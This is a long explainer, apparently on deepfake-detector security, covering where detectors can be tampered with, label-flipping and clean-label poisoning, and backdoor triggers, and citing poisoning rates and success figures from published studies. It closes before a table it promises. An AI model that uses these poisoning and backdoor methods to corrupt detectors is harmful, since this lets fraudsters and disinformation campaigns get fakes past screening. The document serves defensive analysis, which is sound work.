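# Securing the data pipelines and models behind deepfake detectors

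## How a deepfake detector works and where it can be tampered with

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that software has generated or altered to pass for genuine. A deepfake detector is a trained model, with the software around it, that scores media as real or fake. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) dates research on detectors to late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" released face-swap videos of celebrities.

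Detectors are now in everyday use. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) lists online platform moderation, newsroom fact-checking, forensic screening of evidence and election protection as practical applications. In finance, some businesses have used detectors to find active accounts that fraudsters had opened with deepfakes, and others have blocked such accounts at the application stage, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake Detection Market Report Buyers Guide* (2025). The newest use is in live calls, where Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop were adding continuous fraud detection, as *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reported.

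A deepfake detector's verdict depends on the media the developer used to train it, the model file, the settings, and the software running at the time, none of which the people relying on the verdict see. Someone who can change any of these may be able to change the verdict without altering the media being tested.

### From score to verdict

A deepfake detector is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "real" and "fake". *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (Cao and Gong, 2021) describes the usual design for faces. A face extractor, generally an off-the-shelf program, finds and crops the face, and a face classifier, usually a neural network, then judges the crop. The network outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a more suspicious item. The software calls an item fake if its score is above a set threshold.

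Suppose a detector scores eight clips. The four fakes get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four real clips get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four fakes, so its true positive rate is 75%. It also flags one of the four real clips, so its false positive rate is 25%.

A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item. The eight clips make 16 pairs of one fake and one real clip, and the fake has the higher score in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If someone moves the threshold to 0.75, the true positive rate falls to 50% and the false positive rate to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.81 because the scores have not changed.

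A detector can have a high AUC and still give many wrong verdicts in practice. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested the production detector of their own company, BitMind, on 814 video clips that had circulated online in 2024. Its AUC was 0.822. At the company's fixed threshold of 0.5, it caught 224 of 385 fakes (58%) and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 real clips (14%). At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of real clips, it caught 24% of the fakes. On pictures in which a program called LaMa had filled in one region, the company's image detector had a near-perfect AUC of 0.98 but caught only 41% of the altered pictures at a threshold of 0.5.

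Developers choose thresholds in different ways. *When Normality Shifts* (2026), a study of fake speech, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of genuine recordings, so about one in a hundred recordings in that set is wrongly flagged as fake. It then re-estimates the threshold on simulated live traffic, with fakes mixed in at fixed rates. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) recommends thresholds that differ by setting and change over time. Because thresholds change for legitimate reasons, tampering with one is easier to disguise as a routine update.

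### The training pipeline

The training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting media to releasing a trained detector. Cao and Gong's experiment follows most of these steps.

*Collect.* The media came from two public sources, FaceForensics++ and Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. FaceForensics++ holds 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes that its creators made from them with four methods. Anyone who contributes to such a collection, or controls a site that hosts part of it, could slip in altered media. They would need to control only some of the items and wouldn't need access to the developer's systems.

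FaceForensics++ made its own manipulated videos, so labeling them as real or fake required no human judgment. For media gathered from the internet or from customers' uploads, someone has to decide which label applies. An annotator could mislabel items on purpose, and anyone with write access to the label file could change the labels without editing any images.

*Preprocess.* Cao and Gong used Dlib, an open-source package, to find each face. They enlarged the crop by a factor of 1.3, resized it to 299 by 299 pixels and rescaled the pixel values. Every training item passes through this code, so an attacker who controls the script, or a library it calls, can influence the whole dataset.

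*Train.* Developers usually start from an existing model. The leading face classifiers of the time began as Xception, a general image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, which developers then trained further on faces. The supplier of the pretrained network could therefore tamper with the detector, as could anyone able to change the training code or the machine it runs on. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, warns that bad data can compromise a model and any later model built on it.

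During validation, the developer tests the model on media held back from training. Someone who controls the test set or the reported results can get a bad model approved. A bad model can also pass by accident if the test media come from the same corrupted source as the training media, because they share its faults and the model scores well on them.

*Release.* The developer copies the model file, the threshold and the other settings to a server or to users' devices. An intruder with write access to the storage that holds these files before release could replace them without knowing anything about how the developer trained the model.

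### The inference pipeline

The inference pipeline runs from receiving a file to reporting a verdict on it. BitMind's system for face videos is a concrete case.

*Receive and decode.* The sender controls the file until it arrives. After that, anyone tampering with it must control the app, the connection or the server. BitMind's software decodes the video with ffmpeg, a widely used open-source tool, and samples about 16 frames. An attacker who controls the decoder or the sampling rule can choose which frames reach the model.

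*Find the face or the speech.* A second program crops the face, or the centre of the frame if it finds no face. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an attack on this kind of step in phone apps. Without any knowledge of the models, researchers injected code that changed image parameters during preprocessing, and compromised 81.56% of 320 apps built with the MLKit toolkit. These were apps of many kinds, on devices that an attacker can modify, so the figure does not apply to a detector on a well-guarded server. The method would still work on any detector that does not check its cropping code for tampering.

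*Score.* The model scores groups of frames, and the software combines the scores, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. To tamper with this step, an attacker must control the model file or the code that combines the scores. Miyachi and Uys mention optional customer-specific weights that replace the default model where they exist, so there may be more than one model file to protect.

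*Apply the threshold and report.* The threshold is a number in the settings, so anyone who can edit the settings can change it. The report can also be tampered with. In the workflow that Erokhin and Komendantova propose, items with a high risk score or high uncertainty go to a human reviewer, and the platform lets the rest through, subject to logging and later audit. Someone who could alter scores before they reach the review queue could keep a fake from the reviewer, even if the model had scored it correctly.

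### Attacks by stage and by capability

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on classifiers along similar lines, separating the training stage from the deployment stage. An attacker at the training stage may control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code, and the result is some form of poisoning. At the deployment stage, the attacker manipulates the finished model's inputs or probes it for information. The taxonomy also names six attacker capabilities, which the right-hand column applies to a detector.

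| Capability | Meaning in the NIST taxonomy | Example for a deepfake detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some training items | Adding doctored clips to a public dataset |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels of the altered items | Doctored clips that still carry correct labels |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | A supplier ships an altered pretrained network |
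| Source code control | Changing the learning algorithm's code or its libraries | A tampered image library in the training script |
| Testing data control | Altering inputs to the deployed model | Adding faint noise to a fake before uploading it |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing labels or scores | Trying many versions of a fake on a public upload page |

Some attacks need two of these. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned in training, that makes the model err only when a particular pattern (the trigger) is present. To plant a backdoor through the data and then use it, an attacker must alter training items and later add the trigger to the fake. Vassilev and colleagues also grade attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know the whole system, to "black-box" attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to query it.

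The taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity, so none of its six capabilities covers an edited threshold well. This gap matters because editing the threshold may be among the easiest changes to make and the easiest for a detector's owner to overlook.

### Integrity, accuracy, evasion and drift

Integrity here means that the data, model, settings and software are what their owner approved. This is narrower than NIST's usage, in which an "integrity violation" is any attack that forces wrong predictions, including one that only alters the input.

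A detector can perform poorly even if no one has tampered with it. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, MacDermott (2026) surveyed 59 people in digital forensics, policing, consultancy and research, most of them in the UK. Of these, 14 called current detection tools ineffective and 9 called them reasonably effective. Critics cited false positives and negatives, underdeveloped tools, and detection lagging behind generation. These are all accuracy problems that can occur without tampering.

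In evasion, an attacker alters the fake so that the detector misses it, without changing the detector itself. Drift is a fall in accuracy that occurs when the media change but the detector does not. All four problems can look the same to a user, who sees only a missed fake. Three cases help distinguish them.

A detector can fail on fakes from a generator whose output was absent from its training data, even if nobody has tampered with the detector. When Cao and Gong trained classifiers on fakes from one method and tested them on fakes from another, accuracy fell almost to guessing. They count the deliberate choice of a new generator as a way of evading detection, but the same loss is drift if the public simply takes up new software. As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance treats slow decline as a sign of drift and abrupt change as a sign of an attack on the model. This rule is weak for deepfakes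 because a popular new generator can arrive overnight, and the guidance itself lists completely new kinds of input among the causes of drift.

A mislabelled training set is harder to classify. The detector has an accuracy problem if tired annotators made honest mistakes and the owner approved their work, but an integrity problem if someone introduced the same errors after approval, even though the resulting model could be identical. The distinction is less clear when a contributor deliberately supplies false labels before approval, because a comparison with the approved copy finds no difference. The NSA guidance uses a broader definition of data integrity, taken from the US intelligence community, that also covers the data's origin and lineage, and the set fails under that definition. Approval therefore gives little assurance unless the owner has checked who assigned the labels and how. Testing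 the finished model may not make up for skipping that check, since Cao and Gong found that flipping about a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.04.

Raising the threshold without the owner's approval is a clear breach of integrity, but ordinary measurements can miss it. In the eight-clip example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 left the AUC at 0.81. Accuracy also stayed at six out of eight, because the detector missed one more fake but raised one fewer false alarm. The change doesn't alter the model file or the training data, and it gives users with genuine media less to complain about. If the owner had approved it, the same change would have been a legitimate decision to tolerate more missed fakes, so only a record of the approved setting can show whether someone tampered with the threshold.

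### Why detectors are exposed

Like many classifiers, deepfake detectors depend on outside data, but they draw on a small, shared stock of it. *The Deepfakes We Missed* traces the major benchmarks to one template, set by FaceForensics++ and extended by Celeb-DF and the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Erokhin and Komendantova note that DeepfakeBench, a standard comparison of detectors, also trains the detectors it compares on FaceForensics++. A fault in such a widely used dataset can affect many detectors at once. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* warns that attackers can also use public benchmarks and models to tune their fakes until the telltale cues disappear.

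Detectors also need frequent updates, and every update sends new material through the training pipeline. The NSA guidance calls for fresh verification and validation each time new data enters a model. That could be demanding for a company like BitMind, which draws on an open competition where outside participants supply synthetic media and submit detectors. New generators can enter the test material within hours, and the winning detector becomes the basis of the company's next production model. Participants earn more when their fakes fool the current detectors. Miyachi and Uys present this as a defence against drift, and in their tests later versions did score better on recent fakes. But it also means that outsiders supply both training media and the starting point for the production model. The competition verifies the provenance metadata of submitted media and checks whether they match the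 requested prompt, and BitMind trains the winning model further before release. The media checks can establish that a clip is synthetic and on topic, but they are not designed to find a clip made to corrupt the model.

Finally, detectors have opponents who benefit from their mistakes. About eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from half a million two years earlier, according to the UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (2026). Criminals use them to trick people into handing over money and to impersonate relatives, and hostile actors use them to mislead the public. What an attacker gains from a missed fake depends partly on what the detector's verdict controls. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* advises against making a detector the main gate for payments or authentication, and recommends using it to flag items for a second check. A bank that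 follows this advice gives a fraudster less reason to corrupt its detector, because a false "real" verdict would no longer be enough to release the money.

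## How poisoned training data weakens a detector

Data poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the resulting model makes the errors an attacker wants. In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. They also demonstrated a narrower attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

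An attacker can poison a deepfake detector's training data to lower its accuracy overall, until the owner withdraws it or its users stop trusting it. Targeted poisoning instead makes the detector misclassify chosen items, such as one fake video of an election candidate, without changing its other results. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the detector pass any fake that carries a trigger. An accuracy test on well-labelled media should reveal general degradation, but an error on a single video hardly changes the average.

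"Dirty-label" poisoning makes labels wrong, while "clean-label" poisoning leaves them correct. Clean-label poisoning is harder to do well, but it needs no access to the labels, and checking the labels won't reveal it.

### How training data moves a score

Training is a search for the model parameters, θ, that best fit the labelled data. Write f(x; θ) for the score, between 0 and 1, that the model gives item x, and y for the item's label, with 1 for fake and 0 for real. A loss function ℓ gives a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. Training then looks for

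θ* = argmin over θ of [ ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

where "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the sum smallest. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for an item labelled fake and −log(1 − score) for one labelled real. An item labelled fake costs 0.11 if the model scores it 0.9, and 2.30 if the model scores it 0.1. If someone flips its label to "real", the two costs swap, and training pushes the score down instead of up.

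A simplified case shows how many labels an attacker must flip to change a verdict. Suppose a group of images is so alike that the model has to give them all the same score, s, and that a share p of them is labelled "fake". The average loss, −p log(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − s), is smallest when s = p, so the score settles at p. If the group is 100 fakes and ten have the wrong label, the score is 0.9 and the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't change. If 60 have the wrong label, the score is 0.4 and all 100 pass as real. At that threshold, the attacker must mislabel more than half of the images that resemble the target, though these may be a tiny part of the dataset.

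A targeted attacker looks for the poisoned items P that minimise ℓ(f(x_t; θ_P), 0), where x_t is the fake that should pass as real and θ_P is the result of training on the clean data plus P. An attacker who wants to degrade the detector more generally maximises the loss over all the test items. Both are nested optimisation problems, because evaluating a candidate P exactly requires retraining the model. Even the fastest attacks that tackle this problem directly take several days to compute, according to Murphy's University of Edinburgh dissertation, *Investigating Robustness of Deepfake Detectors under Feature Collision Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024).

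### Scattered and concentrated label errors

In 2021 Cao and Gong trained a face classifier on about 933,000 faces, roughly half of them fake. They switched the labels on a growing share of these faces, from real to fake and fake to real, but did not alter the test images. With correct labels, the classifier was 96% accurate. The table compares their results with the simplified case above.

| Share of labels flipped | Score for fakes in the simplified case | Result that Cao and Gong measured |
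|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | Accuracy fell by 0.04 |
| 37.5% | 0.625 | Accuracy fell by 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.5 | The classifier called every test image real |

At 37.5%, about 350,000 labels were wrong. Cao and Gong suspect that redundancy protected the classifier, since correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones for each kind of face. At 50%, the labels carried no information about the images. Cao and Gong think the classifier chose "real" because the training set held slightly more real faces. That explanation is doubtful because flipping half of each class would make the two labels equally common. The classifier may have chosen "real" by chance.

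Real labelling errors may do more damage than this experiment suggests. The FaceForensics++ part of the data drew its 367,000 real training faces from only 720 videos, around 500 frames from each, so a frame with a flipped label had many near-copies with correct labels. But when an annotator who labels whole clips makes a mistake, every frame in the clip gets the wrong label, and no correctly labelled near-copies remain to offset the error.

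Flipped labels can also shift a detector's scores even when its measured accuracy stays the same. In the simplified case, flipping 37.5% of the labels lowers the score for fakes from 1 to 0.625 and raises the score for real items from 0 to 0.375. A threshold of 0.5 still separates them perfectly, but a company that had set its threshold at 0.75 to avoid false alarms would miss every fake.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can flip far fewer. In a 2021 study that Murphy describes, Cole Russell got chosen fakes past detectors trained on FaceForensics++ by flipping 50 to 250 training labels. Russell flipped the labels of fakes made from the same source face as the chosen fake, so the errors fell on the images most like it. Russell had to control the labels and know which fakes shared a source face.

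### Poisoned images with correct labels

A feature-collision attack aims for the same concentration without any wrong labels. The last layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the image's pixels. The attacker alters genuine photos slightly so that their features come close to those of the target fake. An annotator sees a genuine photo and correctly labels it "real", but the target fake's features are now close to those of photos with that label.

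Murphy tested poisoning on three detectors: an Xception network given whole frames, another given face crops, and a smaller network, Meso, also given face crops. The attacker could add 20 or 50 images to the training set and had a copy of the network that computed the features, but could not set labels. Murphy repeated each test eight times with different targets and measured the detector's estimate of the probability that the target was real, before and after poisoning.

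The attack failed when Murphy trained all the layers. Across five versions of the test, the mean probability of "real" stayed below 1%. This is probably because training all the layers changes the features, so images the attacker had placed near the target no longer end up there.

Murphy then froze the earlier layers and trained only the last one, which keeps the features fixed. The face-crop Xception network's mean probability of "real" for the targets rose from 0.31 to 0.37, so the average target still counted as fake. These results are too weak to support Murphy's conclusion that detectors trained this way are definitely vulnerable. With eight repeats, the mean increase of 0.063 (standard error 0.033) was not significant at the usual 5% level. The detector was also only 73% accurate before the attack. The whole-frame version was 54% accurate, close to guessing, so its small rise is weak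 evidence.

The failed attacks don't establish that full training is safe either. Murphy extracted more than two million frames from FaceForensics++, so 50 images was a very small number by comparison. Murphy notes that poisoning studies often alter between 0.1% and 30% of a training set. Newer feature-collision attacks also work better against full training. Still, a developer who freezes a public pretrained network gives attackers fixed features they can study in advance. Training all the layers removes that advantage, and in Murphy's tests it also raised the face-crop detector's accuracy to about 95%.

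### Routes into the training set

MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says attackers can introduce poisoned data through the supply chain or after breaking into a system. Most attackers cannot reach an existing training database, but they may be able to supply new data to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* makes this point about public malware collections. Attackers can also supply data to deepfake detectors in several ways.

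Third-party datasets are one source of poisoned training data. *Where the Devil Hides* (2025), a study of backdoors in deepfake detectors, considers attackers who buy triggers from a data provider and use them to get any fake face past a detector. In this scenario, the provider controls the images and usually the labels.

An attacker needs less access to poison crowdsourced or scraped media. Cao and Gong imagine an attacker who poses as ordinary social media users and uploads poisoned faces. This attacker controls only the uploads, so dirty-label poisoning is possible only if the developer's labeling method allows it, for example by accepting the uploader's own description as the label.

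Outsourced labelling gives a contractor control of the labels but not the images. If one annotator labels every clip from one generator or in one language, that person's errors, whether honest or deliberate, are concentrated in a single group of similar clips. Dividing each group among several annotators keeps any one person from labelling most of it.

If a platform retrains its detector on user reports, false reports can poison the training data. People may report a fake as genuine to protect it, or a genuine video as fake to have it taken down. Even honest reports are poor labels because, as Murphy notes, people overestimate their ability to recognise deepfakes.

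A detector's mistakes can poison the next version's training data even without an attacker, if a platform labels new uploads with its current detector and trains the next version on them. The harm would come when a new generator appeared. Cao and Gong's classifiers caught only 0% to 24% of the fakes made with a method absent from their training data. At those rates, at least three-quarters of the new generator's fakes would enter the training set labelled "real". Because most of these similar images would have the wrong label, the next detector would learn to classify them as real. The platform can break this loop by having people check a random sample of all the labels, not just the uncertain ones, because a detector can label a fake as real with high confidence.

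### What happened to spam and malware filters

The best-documented attempts at poisoning through submissions come from spam and malware filtering. In *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), the head of Google's anti-abuse research described spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any succeeded. Among other measures, he recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, which makes it harder for a small group to supply most of the data.

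Bursztein also describes the opposite tactic, abusing feedback to hurt legitimate content. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores. In a similar campaign against a deepfake detector, people could report a politician's genuine speech as fake. If those reports became training labels, the detector could start to flag other footage of the same politician.

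A malware case shows false labels spreading through a shared service. VirusTotal runs submitted files through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines, and developers use the results to label training data. Someone used a code-altering tool to turn a ransomware sample into many variants and uploaded them to the service. According to the VirusTotal case study in the Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, several vendors began to classify these files as the same ransomware, even though most of the files would not run. The case study describes the files as poisoning the data from which models learn to recognise the ransomware. Researchers at the security company McAfee reported the case, which is also listed in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

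Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, measured how mislabelled files of this kind affect a detector. They altered harmless Android apps so that, on average, 20 antivirus engines flagged them as malicious, and then trained malware detectors on data that included the apps. With 1% of the training set poisoned, performance fell by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. To make a detector flag a chosen harmless app, they had to poison only 0.015% of the training data, or six files in 40,000.

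These cases apply best to a deepfake detector that learns continuously from the public. A platform that retrains on user reports is in much the same position as Gmail. A developer who labels scraped videos by the agreement of several existing detectors resembles the users of VirusTotal, since anything that fools most of those detectors gets a false label. The comparison is weak for a detector trained once on FaceForensics++, because its labels did not come from the public. Lan and colleagues' percentages also don't apply to deepfake detectors. Antivirus engines often react to a small fragment of a file, which let the researchers set off a false label without changing the parts of the app that the detectors examined, whereas a deepfake detector and the people who label its training media look at the same picture or recording.

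### Contamination without an attacker

Developers need genuine media for the "real" class, and many collect it from the web, where AI-generated images now circulate without labels. Some of these images will end up in that class by accident. The tolerance for scattered errors that Cao and Gong found in detectors is a poor guide to the damage, because accidental fakes are likely to come disproportionately from a few popular generators.

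Suppose a developer collects 100,000 "real" photos, but 1% of them (1,000 images) came from one new image generator. The developer also has 500 images from that generator in the "fake" class. Two-thirds of the generator's images are therefore labeled "real", so in the simplified case their score settles at 0.33 and the detector passes them. Because 99% of the "real" class is still correct, the problem would barely affect an overall accuracy figure. Using photos taken before the generator existed avoids this problem, but a detector trained only on old photos may do worse on pictures from new cameras.

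Protective perturbations, faint changes that people can add to their own photos to stop others from using them in deepfakes, are a less obvious source of contamination. *FaceShield* (2025), for example, is designed to hide facial features from face-swapping software. Researchers are still developing these methods. In *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, Baek, Seo and colleagues set out a common way to compare how well they disrupt generators and how robust they are.

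Photos protected against face swapping can weaken a detector when its developer collects them for training. Developers often make training fakes by running face-swapping software on genuine photos, but protected photos contain a perturbation that distorts the swap. A detector that learns from these distorted fakes may do worse on convincing ones. *DeepFake Disrupter* (2022) argues that disrupted images might still fool detectors even if they look broken to people, because detectors process images differently. If the perturbation appears almost only in the "real" class, the detector may also mistakenly learn to treat it as a sign of a genuine photo.

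Some methods of protecting photos deliberately poison the data that deepfake makers train on. Without poisoning, deepfake makers can collect protected photos and retrain their generators to overcome the protection. *Boosting Active Defense Persistence* (2025) addresses this by combining disruption with poisoning, so that retraining on the photos damages the generator. A detector's developer who trains a generator on the same photos, to produce examples for the "fake" class, could damage that generator too. The person who protected the photos meant no harm to the detector and would probably want it to work.

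### Whether intent matters

A wrong label has the same effect on training whether it was planted or accidental, because the training objective contains only items and labels. A developer who searches only for signs of malice will miss AI-generated photos that ended up in the "real" class by accident. It makes more sense to check labels and error rates separately for each generator, source, contributor and annotator, since most of a group can be mislabeled while the dataset as a whole looks fine.

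Such checks are less reliable against deliberate poisoning than against accidental contamination, which does not adapt to them. If a sample of 500 photos from a website contains five accidental fakes, the rest of the site's photos probably contain fakes at a similar rate. But an attacker who knows how the developer takes the sample can keep poisoned items out of it, or use clean-label images that pass inspection.

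The right response to bad training data depends on whether the errors were accidental or deliberate. Correcting the labels and retraining may be enough after an honest mistake, but if someone poisoned the data deliberately, the developer may have found only the items that the attacker hid badly. The developer then has to suspect everything else from the same contributor or account, including contributions to earlier versions of the detector, and keep the bad files as evidence instead of deleting them. Because the cause is often unclear at first, it is safer to set the suspect source aside until the developer knows how the errors got in.

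## Backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal

Owners can notice data poisoning that makes a detector less accurate overall, but they may miss a backdoor because the detector still catches ordinary fakes and passes genuine media. The detector makes the attacker's chosen mistake only when an item carries the trigger, and an accuracy test is unlikely to include such items.

### Measuring a backdoor

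*Where the Devil Hides* sets out the attack formally. The clean training set holds N items. The attacker picks n of them from one class, adds the trigger to each, and gives each the target label, y*, which is the verdict the attacker wants for triggered items. The poisoning rate is n/N. The developer then trains a detector on the altered set in the usual way. Two measurements describe the outcome:

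clean accuracy = (untriggered test items with the correct verdict) / (all untriggered test items)

attack success rate = (triggered test items with the verdict y*) / (all triggered test items)

The triggered test items must have a true label other than y*, since otherwise a correct verdict would count as a successful attack. The backdoor works if the attack success rate is high, and it stays hidden if clean accuracy is close to that of a detector trained on the unaltered set.

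An attacker who wants fakes to pass chooses "real" as the target label. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to fakes and labels them "real". Little else in these images fits that label, so training pushes the detector to treat the trigger as a sign of a genuine image. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to genuine images and keeps their correct labels. The detector could classify these images from the face alone, so it learns the trigger less readily, and the attacker usually has to poison more images.

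Researchers measure a backdoor by testing the detector twice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, measured clean accuracy on an unmodified test set and attack success on a copy with the trigger stamped on it. Owners who don't know the trigger cannot make the stamped copy, so they cannot run the second test.

Testing a detector on held-back training data won't reveal a backdoor if the data was poisoned before it was split. Suppose 5% of a supplier's images are fakes that contain the backdoor's trigger and are labelled "real", and the developer sets aside a random tenth of the images as a test set. About 5% of the test images will also be mislabelled fakes with the trigger. A backdoored detector classifies them as real, and because this matches their labels, the errors are scored as correct answers. A detector without the backdoor could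 score up to five percentage points lower.

### What experiments on face detectors found

In 2021, Cao and Gong tested an attack in which the attacker controlled both images and labels. They added a small chessboard grid, covering 0.1% of the image, to 5% of the 933,000 training faces from their label-flipping test and labelled all of those faces "real". A detector trained on clean data still caught nearly all the fakes that carried the grid. After poisoning, the true positive rate on those fakes fell to 0. Cao and Gong did not report how the poisoned detector performed on faces without the grid, so their experiment shows that a backdoor can work but not that an ordinary test would miss it.

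*Where the Devil Hides* (2025) tested backdoor attacks on eight detectors, four general-purpose image networks and four designed for deepfakes, using 10,000 real and 10,000 fake images from FaceForensics++. In the clean-label test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the real images, or 5% of the whole set. Between 90% and 98% of fakes with the trigger then passed as real, depending on the detector. Accuracy on images without the trigger changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and it rose for five of the eight detectors.

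The 5% figure leaves out some of the tampering. The researchers also added other versions of the trigger to half of the fake images, keeping the correct labels, so they changed about 30% of the images in all. They did this to tie the backdoor to a passcode, so that someone who had the trigger-making software but not the passcode could not use it. Wrong passcodes worked on no more than 9% of fakes. The extra images seem unnecessary for a backdoor without a passcode. In a separate comparison, apparently run without them, the same method averaged 97% across four detectors at the 5% rate.

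In the study's dirty-label test, the researchers put the trigger on real faces and labelled them "fake". The trigger then made detectors flag genuine faces as fake, with success rates of 99% to 100%. Someone could use this to discredit a politician's genuine video by adding the trigger to a copy, circulating it, and citing the detector's verdict as proof that the video is fake. The study's introduction warns of a different risk, that deepfakes will slip past detectors. The dirty-label rates do not directly measure that risk, and the clean-label results are the relevant evidence for it.

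A trigger can be a feature of the generated face itself, such as an unusually wide smile on a young face, rather than a pattern added to a finished picture. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested such triggers in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* Their attacker did not know the detector or have its training data, but could add falsely labeled images to the training set. At a poisoning rate of 2.78%, between 97% and 99% of fakes with the trigger passed as real. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.2 percentage points, and the detector still caught over 99% of fakes that the attacker had generated without the trigger. The task was easy, though, as the detector was 99.99% accurate before the attack, far better than detectors do on media from the open internet.

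### Detectors that make their own fakes

Some detectors learn from genuine faces only. During training, the software blends two real faces, or two versions of the same face, and labels the result "fake". The detector learns to spot the traces that blending leaves.

This design hinders a clean-label backdoor. If an attacker plants a trigger in a genuine face, the blending step copies the trigger into a fake made from that face, so the trigger appears under both labels. As in the simplified case from the previous section, a trigger that appears equally often under each label pulls the score towards 0.5 and doesn't help the detector tell genuine faces from fakes.

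*Poisoned Forgery Face* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps. The attacker altered genuine faces in 10% of the videos and left the labels unchanged. The paper measured the effect with a variant of AUC that gives the chance that an ordinary fake scores as more suspicious than a fake carrying the trigger. A value of 0.5 means the trigger has no effect, and 1 means every triggered fake scores as more genuine than every ordinary one.

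Xception, an ordinary detector, was highly vulnerable to four of the seven attacks that Liang and colleagues tried. Those four scored above 0.99, while a simple patch scored only 0.62. On SBI and Face X-ray, two detectors that make their own fakes, the six older attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.72. Liang and colleagues then designed a trigger that the blending step disrupts, so that the copies in the fakes no longer match the original. It scored 0.85 on SBI and 0.80 on Face X-ray. Adding this trigger to fakes lowered the average score SBI gave them from 0.56 to 0.16.

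The protection was weaker when Liang and colleagues tested the same detectors on Celeb-DF, a different collection of deepfakes. Their trigger scored 0.97 on SBI and 0.99 on Face X-ray, and one of the older attacks rose to 0.87 and 0.96. Training this way makes attacks harder, but developers can't rely on it alone.

### Face anti-spoofing and speech

Face anti-spoofing software checks whether someone is holding a printed photo or a screen up to a face-recognition camera. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make two such detectors accept a particular spoof image. They replaced images of live faces in the training set with near-identical versions that contained hidden features of the spoof image, and kept the correct labels.

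The attack reached 100% success on one dataset, but only at injection rates of 50% and 60%, apparently measured as a share of the live faces. On another dataset, success was about 40% even at rates of 60% to 80%. Few attackers could replace half of a developer's genuine images, although Iwamatsu and colleagues call the threat realistic. In one of the two cases with 100% success, a careful owner would probably also notice the backdoor's effect in an accuracy test, because the detector's average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%.

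There is less evidence for speech. *Fake the Real* (2023) tested backdoors at a 1% poisoning rate in systems that recognise spoken commands or identify speakers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 studies and called poisoning "underexplored" in audio. None of the experiments described here planted a backdoor in a detector of fake speech. These detectors are also trained classifiers, so there is no obvious reason they would be immune, but the poisoning rates and success rates from face detectors may not apply to them.

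### Would it work on a deployed detector?

The argument that backdoors threaten detectors in use has four premises: developers train on outside data without checking it properly, an attacker can alter enough of that data, the trigger survives compression and editing, and nobody notices. The experiments support some of these premises much better than others.

Developers train on outside data, including shared public datasets and submissions like those in BitMind's competition. The backdoor studies assume that developers do not check this data well enough to stop an attack, so it is unclear whether real checks would stop one. The best-known datasets come from identifiable research groups. To poison one, an attacker would have to work inside such a group or alter a copy that developers download. It would be easier to poison data through a small data vendor, a labelling contractor or an open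 upload page.

### How much data an attacker must alter

Five percent is arguably a large share of a mixed dataset. If a developer combines ten sources of equal size, an attacker who controls one of them has to poison half of it to reach 5% overall. An attacker with a few accounts on an upload page may never get close to 5%.

Lower poisoning rates can work when the attacker also controls the labels. In *Real is not True*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested dirty-label poisoning rates of 0.5% to 2% on FaceForensics++ and reported attack success of up to 100%. They tested clean-label poisoning at ten times those rates. Their attacker chose the most effective images by training a series of trial detectors, which requires a copy of the training data and some computing power. The table converts the rates in these studies into approximate numbers.

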